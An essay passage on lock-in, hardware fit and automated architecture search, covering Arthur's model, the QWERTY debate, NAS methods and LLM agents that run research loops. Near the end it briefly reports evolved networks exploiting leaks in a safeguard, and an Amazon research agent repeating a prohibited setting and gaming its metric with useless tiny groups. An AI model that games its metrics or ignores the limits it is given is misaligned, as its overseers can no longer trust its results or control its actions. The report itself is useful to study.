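With equal numbers of adopters, B is the better technology on average, by 18 points to 15. At first each laboratory chooses the technology it prefers. But if B gets three adoptions ahead, its extra 6 points outweigh the 5-point preference for A, and laboratories that prefer A choose B too. If A gets six ahead, its extra 12 points outweigh the 11-point preference for B, and every laboratory chooses A. After either point, all laboratories make the same choice, so the lead can only grow.

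Before that, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats it as exactly this kind of random walk. The chance that A gets six ahead before B gets three ahead is

$$\frac{3}{3+6}=\frac13$$

The technology that is worse on average takes the whole market one time in three, and the outcome is decided after 18 adoptions on average. Small subsidies cannot reverse it. Once A leads by 106 adoptions, even a laboratory that prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 201 points to choose B.

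The result holds only if the benefits of adoption keep growing. If they stopped growing after five adoptions, A would never be worth more than 20 to a laboratory that prefers B, and B would always be worth at least 21, so A could not take the whole market. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the article, makes the general point that two technologies can share a market when their improvements run out. Arthur's model also assumes that adopters never change their minds and that nobody promotes either technology. Lock-in is weaker in AI than in the model because laboratories constantly train new models and could choose differently each time, and because investors fund companies such as Sakana and Pathway to promote alternatives.

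Arthur's warning about history applies to AI. If a technology improves with use, it may be better today because it won. He suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way. Petrol gained a small lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two of its designs were temporarily better. Yet a NASA study concluded in 1970 that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional engine and cost no more to fuel.

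### Tools, intuition and equal investment

Fishman and Hancox-Li think machine learning is in a similar position. Researchers have put enormous effort into software for neural networks and have learned from experience how to make them work. Someone who wants to classify images with another kind of method, such as a Bayesian one, lacks good software, has few colleagues to ask, and is less likely to get recognition for the work. Each year spent on neural networks makes further work on them easier, so exploring other methods becomes less attractive relative to exploiting this one, even if the chance of finding something better stays the same.

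They think the only way to learn whether another approach would be more effective is to put a similar amount of time and energy into it. Donoho (2023) goes further in *Data Science at the Singularity*, arguing that other kinds of machine learning would have improved similarly if industry had spent as many billions on them. His evidence is that public contests had already raised face, fingerprint and speech recognition from poor to human-level performance with older methods. He also thinks a different, more efficient architecture could have matched AlexNet, the network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest persuaded the field to adopt deep learning.

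Donoho is probably right that the other methods would have improved, but they might not have improved as much. A method can improve a lot with the first billion dollars spent on it and then level off, and the public contests were much too small to rule that out.

Nobody is going to repeat the last 15 years of research with a different method, but smaller comparisons exist. When transformers overtook convolutional networks on images, they also brought many engineering refinements. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that researchers later added some of those refinements to convolutional networks, which then competed well with transformers on large image collections. Much of the transformer's apparent advantage on images therefore came from engineering that could have gone into convolutional networks. Language looks different so far, since the LSTM fell further behind the transformer in small-scale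 tests by Gundlach's group, even with modern training methods.

Fishman and Hancox-Li also give two examples from biology that help to separate hardware from habit. Real neurons send brief spikes and respond only when their inputs change, which uses little energy. Networks of spiking units have existed since the 1990s but never caught on, in large part because standard chips run them badly. Real neurons also transform each input before adding the inputs up:

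$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)\quad\text{becomes}\quad f\Big(\sum_i w_i\,g_i(x_i)\Big)$$

In many cases this change would take one line of code, yet it hasn't caught on either, so hardware can't be the main obstacle in those cases. Either researchers didn't care about copying biology, as Fishman and Hancox-Li believe, or some of them tried the change and saw no benefit. If they didn't publish those failures, outsiders couldn't tell that anyone had tried.

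### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard, the favourite example of lock-in, has turned out to be a weak one. Christopher Sholes arrived at the layout in 1873 while trying to stop his typewriter from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought machines that used it, and it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout, and Arthur's 1983 paper repeats a report that it was 35% faster.

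*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The strongest claims for the Dvorak keyboard came from a 1944 US Navy study, which the same two economists criticize in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards and gave 18 others more training on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to remove almost half of the QWERTY group's measured gain. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the study himself. *The Dvorak keyboard layout* (Interesting Thing of the Day) reports that a US government test in 1956 found QWERTY at least as efficient.

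Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, defends the original story. He notes that three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite found Dvorak typists 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. He argues that even a small advantage should win in a competitive market unless something blocks it.

Both sides can be right about this. If a typist works four hours a day and becomes 5% faster, she saves about 11 minutes a day. If retraining takes 83 hours, the length of the Navy's Dvorak course, she needs 436 working days to get the time back. Staying with QWERTY is sensible for her and isn't evidence that the market failed. A beginner has nothing to unlearn and might do better with Dvorak, but only if future employers have Dvorak keyboards. So lock-in can preserve a difference of a few per cent, but cases in which it preserved a very large one are much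 harder to find.

Liebowitz and Margolis think roughly the same about technology in general. They doubt that lock-in to inferior products is common, and they list dominant products that lost their position. DOS replaced the operating system CP/M, for example, and Windows later replaced DOS. In machine learning, researchers had two decades of experience with the LSTM, but most of them abandoned it within a few years of the transformer's arrival.

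The transformer had an easier start than most challengers, though. Researchers could train it on the same GPUs, in the same frameworks and with the same backpropagation as the LSTM, often using the same optimiser. They had to give up what they knew about recurrence but could keep nearly everything else. The transformer's success shows that the field will drop a favourite architecture for a clearly better one that fits the existing tools. It is much weaker evidence that the field would switch to a spiking network or a program-synthesis system, which would need new tools as well.

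### When fit to hardware counts as merit

The transformer's designers dropped recurrence partly to make the model suit parallel chips. A design that uses the available chips well trains faster and costs less, which is part of what makes it better for the people paying.

Equal-FLOP comparisons hide this advantage. Suppose a challenger needs half as much arithmetic as a transformer, but its operations use only 5% of a chip's peak speed, while the transformer uses 40%. Training time is the amount of arithmetic divided by the speed actually reached, so the challenger takes

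$$\frac{0.5/0.05}{1/0.40}=4$$

times as long. On a chip that ran both at 40%, it would take half as long as the transformer. The transformer is the better choice for anyone training a model this year, and the challenger may be the better choice for anyone designing the next chip. People who say the transformer won on merit and people who say it won the hardware lottery are often answering these two different questions.

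Some of the fit between architecture and hardware comes from physics and would remain if the chips changed. Moving a number from memory usually takes more time and energy than multiplying it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method, or 500 for every number the chip has to load. Adding the same two tables takes half an addition per number. Any chip with a separate memory will therefore run operations that reuse their data heavily more efficiently, which counts somewhat in favour of architectures built on them. This argument would not apply to an architecture that computes inside the memory, but that would need a different machine.

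Existing hardware favours matrix multiplication more than it favours the transformer in particular. Mixture-of-experts layers and linear attention also consist largely of such multiplications, which is one reason they have spread. Hardware has shaped the leading alternatives to attention as well as attention itself. Most new recurrent layers, for example, give up the extra power of nonlinear updates so that training can run in parallel.

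### Whether switching is getting cheaper

Specialised chips make it more expensive to switch architectures. In June 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers and cannot run convolutional networks or LSTMs. If a company fills its data centres with such chips, a new architecture has to be enough of an improvement to justify the cost of replacing them. But chips wear out and become obsolete, so this barrier is highest just after a company buys them and falls over the next few years.

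*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry may concentrate on transformers because the hardware suits them, and neglect models such as text diffusion, which start from noise or blanks and refine a whole passage in several rounds. But most text diffusion models contain a transformer and process many positions at once, so they also suit parallel chips quite well. A fully nonlinear recurrent network is a better example, because it generally has to process positions one after another.

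For architectures close to the transformer, switching has become much cheaper. Until recently, anyone who wanted to test a hybrid at full size had to train it from the beginning. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, a project at Amazon, start from a finished transformer instead:

1. They work out which attention layers a recurrent layer could most easily replace, and leave the other attention layers alone.
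2. They copy the transformer's weights into the hybrid. The weights that produced queries, keys and values in an attention layer become the starting weights of the recurrent layer that takes its place.
3. They train each new layer to give the same output as the attention layer it replaced.
4. They train the whole model to predict the next token.

The second step works because linear recurrent layers also use queries, keys and values, so the old weights already direct them to useful information. Alibaba trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 transformer on 36 trillion tokens. Turning it into a hybrid took fewer than 150 billion tokens, or about 0.4% as many.

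Their best 32-billion-weight hybrid, with half of its attention layers replaced, scored 3.8 percentage points higher on reasoning tests than the transformer it came from. This gain is not evidence of a better architecture, because the original transformer came within roughly 1% of the hybrid when Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave it the same additional training. The new layers did improve efficiency. The hybrid needs about half the memory for a long text and generates up to 2.3 times as many tokens per second at a length of 128,000 tokens.

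Because each attempt takes little compute, they could also compare several recurrent layers using the same source model, data and settings. Gated KalmaNet, which repeatedly solves a small fitting problem to decide what to remember, beat Gated DeltaNet on long reasoning tasks, and Gated DeltaNet beat Mamba-2. All three beat attention limited to a window of recent tokens, even when the window used up to four times as much memory. The ranking may not hold for models trained from scratch, because this procedure favours layers that can make good use of the source model's attention weights.

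*Zebra-Llama* describes a similar conversion that needed only 7 to 11 billion tokens. The resulting hybrids had 1 to 8 billion weights and learned partly from a transformer at least as large as themselves. They were about as accurate as the original transformers.

Reusing trained weights lets researchers test small changes to an architecture with little compute, but it helps much less with large changes. A hybrid can inherit weights trained on trillions of tokens and needs little further training. A design with no queries or keys can't use those weights and must start from random ones, so its disadvantage compared with the transformer's near relatives has grown. It can still learn from text written by a transformer, as any architecture can. But the cheapest experiments are now the ones closest to the transformer, so a laboratory that chooses experiments by cost will run those.

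If a design needs different hardware, someone has to build that hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. Unconventional AI is trying to change algorithms and chips together. In June 2026 it released its Un-0 models, which are based on oscillators.

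A standard mathematical model shows how oscillators can compute. Each one goes through a cycle, and its position in the cycle is its phase $\theta_i$. Connected oscillators push or pull on one another's phases:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\omega_i+\sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the natural speed of oscillator $i$, and $K_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection to it from oscillator $j$. Suppose two oscillators with the same natural speed start 60 degrees apart. They drift into step if both connections are positive, and to opposite points of the cycle if both are negative. In a large network, the connections determine which pattern of phases the oscillators settle into, so training can adjust the connections as it adjusts the weights of an ordinary network. The input could set some of the phases, and the pattern the oscillators then settle into would be the answer.

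A GPU has to simulate this motion in many small steps, whereas physical oscillators carry it out directly. An oscillator model could therefore look hopeless on a GPU even if it would use far less energy on a chip of its own. A fair test would run each model on the hardware that suits it and compare the energy needed to reach the same accuracy. Before it can run that test, a company has to develop the chip, the software and the training method at the same time, without the years of shared work that developers of a new transformer can build on.

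## Architecture search by algorithm

Chips, software and habit all influence which designs researchers try. A program that generates and tests designs automatically could in principle try a much wider range, which is the aim of neural architecture search. So far these programs have mostly found designs similar to known ones, largely because people decide in advance which designs the program can propose.

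### What a search needs

*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can propose. The search strategy determines which design to try next. The third part is an estimate of how good each design is, which has to take little compute because a search may try thousands of designs.

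A space can be enormous and still narrow. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched for two small modules, or cells, to stack into a full network. Building a cell takes five steps. Each step picks two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outcomes. There are two earlier results to pick from at the first step, three at the second, and so on, so the number of possible descriptions is

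$$\left[(2\cdot3\cdot4\cdot5\cdot6)^2\times8^{10}\right]^2\approx3\times10^{29}$$

All of them describe stacks of convolutions and similar image operations. None contains attention, so no search strategy could have found a transformer there.

Estimating a candidate's quality involves a trade-off between computing time and accuracy. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) estimate that fully training one candidate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, takes four hours on a GPU. Dropping weak candidates early cuts the average to 19 minutes. Sharing one set of weights among all candidates, so that none needs its own training run, cuts it to under a minute. But quick estimates can be badly wrong. Of four designs that they trained, the one ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. Searches also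 usually test small networks, and the ranking of architectures can change with size.

### Reinforcement learning, evolution and gradient descent

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to design others:

1. A recurrent network, the controller, writes a description of a new network one choice at a time, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer.
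2. The program trains the new network and measures its accuracy $R$ on images it has not seen.
3. The program adjusts the controller's weights $\theta$ so that choices that led to above-average accuracy become more likely.

The third step follows the rule

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where $a_t$ is the controller's choice number $t$ and $b$ is a running average of past accuracy. If $b$ is 0.90 and the new network reaches 0.93, all of its choices become more likely, including any bad ones. The rule can separate good choices from bad only by averaging over many networks, which is expensive. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 of them for CIFAR-10, with 800 GPUs running at once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, says that this took two weeks, which comes to 11,200 GPU-days.

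The best image network had an error of 3.65%, slightly lower than that of the best similar human design. The method also found a recurrent cell that beat the previous record on a standard text collection by 3.6 points of perplexity. That cell was one of the two newer designs that lost to a carefully tuned LSTM in the tests by Melis and colleagues.

Evolution needs no controller. Real and colleagues used this procedure:

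1. Train 100 random designs.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent with one random change, such as a different operation or a different input to a step.
4. Train the copy, add it to the population, and remove the oldest design.

Removing the oldest design, rather than a poor one as was usual, keeps the search from narrowing too early. A design that scored well by luck disappears after 100 rounds, and its line survives only if its descendants also score well. Each experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over about a week. Evolution reached about the same final accuracy as reinforcement learning, but sooner, and its networks needed less arithmetic.

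Both methods treat each design as a black box. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice of design itself something that gradient descent can adjust. Normally a connection in the network uses either one operation or another, and there is no slope between the two. DARTS uses all of them at once and takes a weighted average:

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\;o(x)$$

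If three operations have $\alpha$ values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. The program alternates between changing the ordinary weights to lower the loss on the training examples and changing the $\alpha$ values to lower the loss on separate examples. At the end it keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch. In this example it discards a third of the mixture, so the final network can behave quite differently from the one the search was improving.

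DARTS reduced the compute needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. It is still a local method because it moves gradually through a space that people designed.

### How well random search does

Li and Talwalkar compared DARTS with picking designs at random from the same space. Earlier studies had made this comparison with only one, eight or 24 random designs. Li and Talwalkar let the random designs share weights, as DARTS does, so they could evaluate thousands with about the same amount of computation.

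| Search method | Cost (GPU-days) | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A, a later system) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The first two methods searched a different space, so the last two rows are the fairest comparison. In the language task, random search found a recurrent cell with a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the 55.7 published for DARTS, although a second run reached only 56.5. A human-designed LSTM with an improved output layer did better than all of these, at 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 recent papers on search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

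Random search does not always do this well. Real and colleagues found that evolution and reinforcement learning both beat it in their larger space. But in some spaces, the search strategy hardly matters. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers had built earlier spaces to be "dense with good solutions", so even a random draw was likely to be decent.

The best design in such a space can be only slightly better than a standard hand-designed network. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a popular benchmark, the standard network scores 93.97% on CIFAR-10 and the best design in the whole space scores 94.37%. Random search averages 93.70% and evolution 93.92%. The best design has a larger lead on a harder image task, where it scores 47.3% and the standard network 43.6%. The original DARTS scores only 54.3% on CIFAR-10,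 but several of its successors reach 94.36%, which leaves almost nothing to gain there without changing the space.

Researchers have mostly stopped using these methods to find new kinds of network. *einspace* (Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) notes that more than 1,000 papers on architecture search had been published since 2020, yet nearly all the networks in common use had been designed by people. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) still describes the hand-built search space as the main limitation.

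Search remains useful for fitting a network to an unusual task. In one test, on images projected onto a sphere, an ordinary evolutionary search reduced the error from 45.1% to 38.7%, starting from a network that a language model had proposed. Researchers also use search to arrange the layers of hybrid networks, as Armin Thomas and colleagues did in 2024 and Bilge Acun and colleagues did in 2025. But people supplied the attention, convolution and recurrent layers that the programs arranged.

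### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le used the transformer as the starting point for an evolutionary search. The resulting Evolved Transformer added convolutions and parallel branches. With about 7 million weights, it beat the original on English-to-German translation by 0.7 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of agreement with human translations. But at larger sizes, Tay and colleagues found the Evolved Transformer clearly worse than the standard transformer.

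The search was also expensive. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) cites a cost of up to $150,000 on 200 of Google's chips. A method related to DARTS ran on eight GPUs for about $1,250 and found designs that did slightly better in three of four runs.

So and colleagues' next search, which produced Primer, worked at a lower level, changing individual instructions in the program that defines a transformer language model. Most of the benefit came from two changes. One squares the output of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a short convolution after the layers that produce queries, keys and values, so that each of these also depends on the few preceding tokens. So and colleagues reported in 2021 that a Primer with 1.9 billion weights needed a third of the transformer's training compute to reach the same performance on new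 tasks.

Primer's changes lasted better than the Evolved Transformer's. Nvidia used the squared function in its Nemotron models, and Gated DeltaNet also has short convolutions after its queries, keys and values, although its designers may not have taken them from Primer. Search has therefore contributed useful parts to language models, but they are small and fit into the existing design. This is roughly what one would expect from a search that starts at the transformer and keeps whatever improves it.

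### AutoML-Zero

In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues tested whether a program could invent machine learning from ordinary arithmetic. Each candidate is a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the right answer. The search can use 65 operations of the kind taught by the end of high school, such as multiplying a list by a number, but no ready-made layers or derivatives. Each program starts empty, and a mutation inserts, removes or changes an instruction, or rewrites a whole part.

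Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one in ten million random programs did as well as a standard method. Real and colleagues made the search feasible by using tiny tasks on which one processor core could test thousands of programs per second.

In one experiment, another network had generated the answers, and the search had to find a program that could learn 100 such tasks. It found a two-layer network and a way to train it. The network predicts

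$$h=\max(0,Mx),\qquad \hat y=u\cdot h$$

and after each example with correct answer $y$, it computes $e=\eta\,(y-\hat y)$ and makes the updates

$$M\leftarrow M+e\,(s\odot u)\,x^{T},\qquad u\leftarrow u+e\,s$$

where $s$ is 1 for every unit that was active and 0 for the others. The first update is exactly what backpropagation prescribes. The second is an approximation, since the true gradient would use $h$ in place of $s$. This is an impressive rediscovery, but the researchers had limited the operations to those that a two-layer network needs.

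They then allowed the full range of operations and set tasks that involved telling two classes of image apart. After five days on 10,000 processes, the best program was 84.1% accurate, compared with 82.2% for a tuned two-layer network. The search had rediscovered several known techniques, including adding noise to the input and using a sum of past weights to make predictions. The program also still used gradients, even though the search could have produced something other than a neural network. This is some evidence that gradient descent is a good method and not just a habit, but the evidence is limited because the tasks were small and the reference methods were simple.

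The search space had hidden restrictions. Its programs handled one example at a time and had no loops, so the search would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. The programs also couldn't express convolutions. Because the space built in almost no other assumptions, the search took enormous effort to reach ideas from the 1980s.

### Building networks from a grammar

Ericsson and colleagues looked for a compromise between ready-made layers and bare arithmetic. Their space, einspace, uses a grammar, an idea they took from *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022). Just as the grammar of a language generates sentences, theirs generates networks. It starts from one symbol for a whole module and repeatedly replaces each module with one of four things:

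- two modules in a row
- a branch into several paths, a module on each path, and an operation that merges them
- a step that rearranges the numbers, a module, and another rearrangement
- a single operation, such as multiplication by a table of weights or a softmax

The grammar can build attention from simpler operations, so the search space includes it without listing it as an option. The grammar makes three copies of the input, multiplies each by its own weights, multiplies two of the results together, applies a softmax, and multiplies by the third result. The same rules can produce convolutional networks. A mutation regenerates everything below a chosen point in a network's construction, so it can change a single operation or most of the network.

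They tested the space on eight varied classification tasks, including text, sound and chess positions.

| Space and method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| einspace, random search | 59.8% |
| einspace, evolution from random designs | 63.7% |
| ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with no search | 72.6% |
| einspace, evolution from ResNet-18 | 78.2% |
| DARTS space, PC-DARTS (an improved DARTS) | 80.3% |
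| DARTS space, random search | 80.4% |

Random search in the narrow space beat evolution in the wide one. Evolution starting from ResNet-18 improved on that network in all eight tasks, but this search again began with a human design. The wide space did help with recognising the language of a text, a task for which convolutions are a poor fit. There, a search that started from several known networks reached 97.9%, against 90.1% for PC-DARTS.

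Woehrle and colleagues extended einspace to language models in November 2026. They had to make sure that no network had access to the text it was supposed to predict. While they were still fixing bugs in this safeguard, evolution produced networks that exploited the leaks every time, which is how the researchers noticed the bugs.

On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, designs evolved from scratch reached a perplexity of 6.11, about equal to a GPT-2-style transformer at 6.14. Designs evolved from that transformer reached 5.66. On children's stories, however, designs evolved from scratch did worse than the transformer (18.36 against 9.00), and designs evolved from the transformer did not improve on it. The largest of these models had fewer than 20 million weights, and each search tried only 1,000 designs.

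All the designs that the search found mix information between tokens with some form of attention. This is only weak evidence that attention is hard to avoid, because the grammar offered only attention-like products and convolutions for this mixing. A search space built from elementary operations can still leave out something important. Adding two ready-made recurrent parts to the grammar raised the best score on one copying task from 82% to nearly 100%.

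### When progress leads the wrong way

A wider search space does not help if the search stays in a small part of it. All these methods favour designs that already score well, but sometimes a search must pass through worse designs to reach a much better one. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such a problem deceptive.

A small maze shows the difficulty. A robot starts at S and has to reach G. The # signs are walls.

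```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . . #
# . # # # . #
# . . S # G #
# # # # # # #
```

Suppose a candidate is a list of moves, a mutation adds one move, and the score is the number of squares across and up or down that separate the robot from G, ignoring walls. At S the distance is 2. The only route goes left, up, across the top and down, and along it the distance is

$$2,\;3,\;4,\;5,\;6,\;5,\;4,\;3,\;2,\;1,\;0$$

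A search that keeps only improvements rejects the first step and never leaves S. It could instead try several moves at once, but the robot needs nine correct moves before it is closer to G than when it started. With four possible directions per move, the chance of guessing all nine is 1 in 262,144.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a remedy in 2008 called novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards doing something new. It stores past behaviours and scores each candidate $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar ones, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

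$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

In the maze, the behaviour is the square where the robot ends up. Stopping one square to the left of S is new, so the search keeps it and builds on it. The maze has only ten squares besides S, and G is the last along the route, so the search reaches G after ten additions. In a 2011 study, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze with misleading dead ends. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for a search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

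Novelty search works well in the maze because walls limit what the robot can do. In an open hall of a million squares, the robot might visit most of them before finding the goal. There are far more ways to build a useless neural network than a good one, so a search for novelty alone would spend nearly all of its time testing useless networks.

Quality-diversity methods reward solutions for being both good and different from one another. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The user picks a few features of a solution and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The program picks a stored solution at random, mutates it, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs in. It keeps the new solution if the cell is empty or if the solution beats the one already there, so a poor solution can survive if it is the best found for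 its cell.

This would solve the problem of the eight designs, in which a laboratory starts at a score of 10 and any one change lowers it. Suppose there is one cell for each combination of architecture and hardware. Changing the hardware lowers the score to 7, but the program keeps the design because its cell was empty. Changing the architecture as well gives 9 and fills another empty cell. Changing the optimiser then gives 15, which replaces the 9 in the same cell.

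In a 2015 study in *Nature*, Antoine Cully, Clune, Mouret and a colleague used MAP-Elites to store thousands of different ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried a few of the stored gaits and, in under two minutes, found one that worked.

Neither novelty search nor MAP-Elites has yet produced an architecture that competes with the transformer in large language models, though they have done respectably on small image benchmarks. LLMatic combines quality-diversity search with variations written by a language model. In a comparison by Yoshimura and colleagues, it scores 94.26% on CIFAR-10 after trying 2,000 designs, which is close to the score of the best design in the search space. On the harder CIFAR-100, it scores 71.6%, about the same as ordinary evolution after trying 500 designs, while the best design scores 73.5%.

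One obstacle is the time each test takes. A simulated robot can test a gait in seconds, so a program can fill thousands of cells, but training even a modest language model takes hours. The other obstacle is choosing the features. For a robot in a maze, final position is an obvious choice. Nobody knows which features of a neural network would lead the search to a better kind of learner, and a grid based on size and depth would probably fill up with transformers of different sizes and depths.

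## Architecture search by AI agents

An ordinary search program can only propose designs built from the parts its programmers gave it. A language model that writes code can propose any network that a programmer could write, and it has been trained on much of the research on network design. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to run the search. The models often improve on the designs they start from, but mostly by combining parts that people had already invented.

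### The basic loop

Karpathy's autoresearch, which he released in early 2026, is the simplest well-known example. It fits into about 630 lines of code and runs on one GPU. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes its three main files. One stays fixed, the agent edits another, and a person writes the third, which contains instructions in plain English. The loop works as follows:

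1. The agent reads the instructions and the current training code.
2. It edits the code. It can change the architecture, the optimiser, the loss or anything else in the file.
3. The program trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts new text.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

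At most 576 such runs fit into two days. *Karpathy Let an AI Agent Tune His Code for 2 Days* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that in that time an agent found 20 improvements to code Karpathy had already spent months tuning, and that they still helped when combined.

The loop always returns to the best version so far, so it can get stuck in the same way as the laboratory with eight possible designs. Unlike that laboratory, the agent can change the architecture and the optimiser in a single edit. But it has to propose both changes at once, and a five-minute test favours versions that learn fastest at the start. Luck also matters more with so many runs, since the best of 576 edits with no real effect would still score about three standard deviations above the average.

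Useful edits also become harder to find. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that in a public set of such loops, wasted training runs became more common late in the search. A language model could often predict which of two edits would help before either was run, but its predictions got worse as the search went on. Giving it a short, focused record of earlier results restored much of its accuracy. In 4,000 training runs over three loops, choosing edits this way led to better final results for the same number of runs.

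Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, which Robert Lange, Yuki Imajuku and Edoardo Cetin introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs rather than only the best one. Language models write the mutations, and the system rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones. It also learns which of several language models is currently producing the best mutations. It found a record arrangement of circles in a square after testing about 150 programs. It also found a new loss for spreading tokens across the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Like the parts Primer's search found, this loss is a useful part for an existing kind of network.

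### Twelve weeks at Amazon

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Karpathy's loop for twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments on two systems. One system represents each book as 128 numbers, placing books bought by the same customers close together. Each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The score is how often a book's six nearest neighbours include the customer's next purchase.

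| Set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
| Four engineer-weeks of tuning by hand | 3.79% |
| One agent that can change only settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| One agent that rewrites the whole training script | 4.17% |
| The same, plus an agent that repairs the code before each run | 5.48% |
| The same, plus an agent that redirects the search when it stalls | 6.90% |

The agent did no better than the engineers until it could rewrite everything. The table somewhat overstates the value of the later helpers, because the team added them one at a time and each new set-up started with everything the earlier ones had found. The 6.90% is from the best of 11 test days, and the average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' score.

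The agents made mistakes that are tolerable in a five-minute loop but not in a 15-hour one. They proposed runs that did not fit into memory. On the other system, which sorts books into a hierarchy of groups, an agent at least six times tested a setting of 100 passes through the data, although its instructions listed this as a failure and prohibited another attempt. It also found that it could raise its score by making the groups so small that the hierarchy was useless. Chandran and colleagues had to add a rule against this.

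Agents also kept making tiny changes to an approach after it had stopped improving results. In the first system, the agent spent five runs combining the same compressed data in new ways. The redirecting agent, which steps in only when the score has stalled, then wrote that the trouble was "an input representation problem" and suggested describing each book by the books that customers buy with it. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three runs. In the other system, a person made the equivalent suggestion, to combine purchase data with the books' text, which led to that system's best result.

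Chandran and colleagues conclude that the agent works well within a paradigm but needs help from outside the loop to move to a new one. However, in the first system that help came from another language model. An agent asked for the next edit tends to propose something close to the last one, while an agent asked to explain why the search has stalled may look further away. So part of the problem may be how people set up the loop, which is easier to fix than a limit of the models. The new direction was fairly modest, since using neighbours in a purchase network is a well-established idea.

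The agent came up with one of its best ideas without redirection. While testing an unrelated loss, it noticed that about 83% of the books had no list of numbers because nobody had bought them together with another book. It added a small network that computes the list from a book's text, so that 5.8 times as many books were covered.

### Agents that design linear attention

Amazon's agents were improving a recommendation system, while *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for language-model architectures. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design that uses the delta rule without gating, and ran 1,773 experiments.

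ASI-Arch keeps the 50 best designs so far. For each experiment, a language model receives one of the top ten to modify, four others as examples, and relevant notes from a library of about 150 that the researchers had drawn from 100 papers. It writes the new design and the reasons for it. Other agents check the code, repair failed runs and write up the results for later rounds. The score of a design is

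$$\text{fitness}=\tfrac13\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\right]$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet, $\sigma$ is a function that flattens out for large improvements, and $J$ is a mark between 0 and 1 from a language model for qualities such as elegance and novelty.

The search used networks with 20 million weights. Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks at that size. The group tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights and classed 105 as state of the art in its comparison. It then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba-2.

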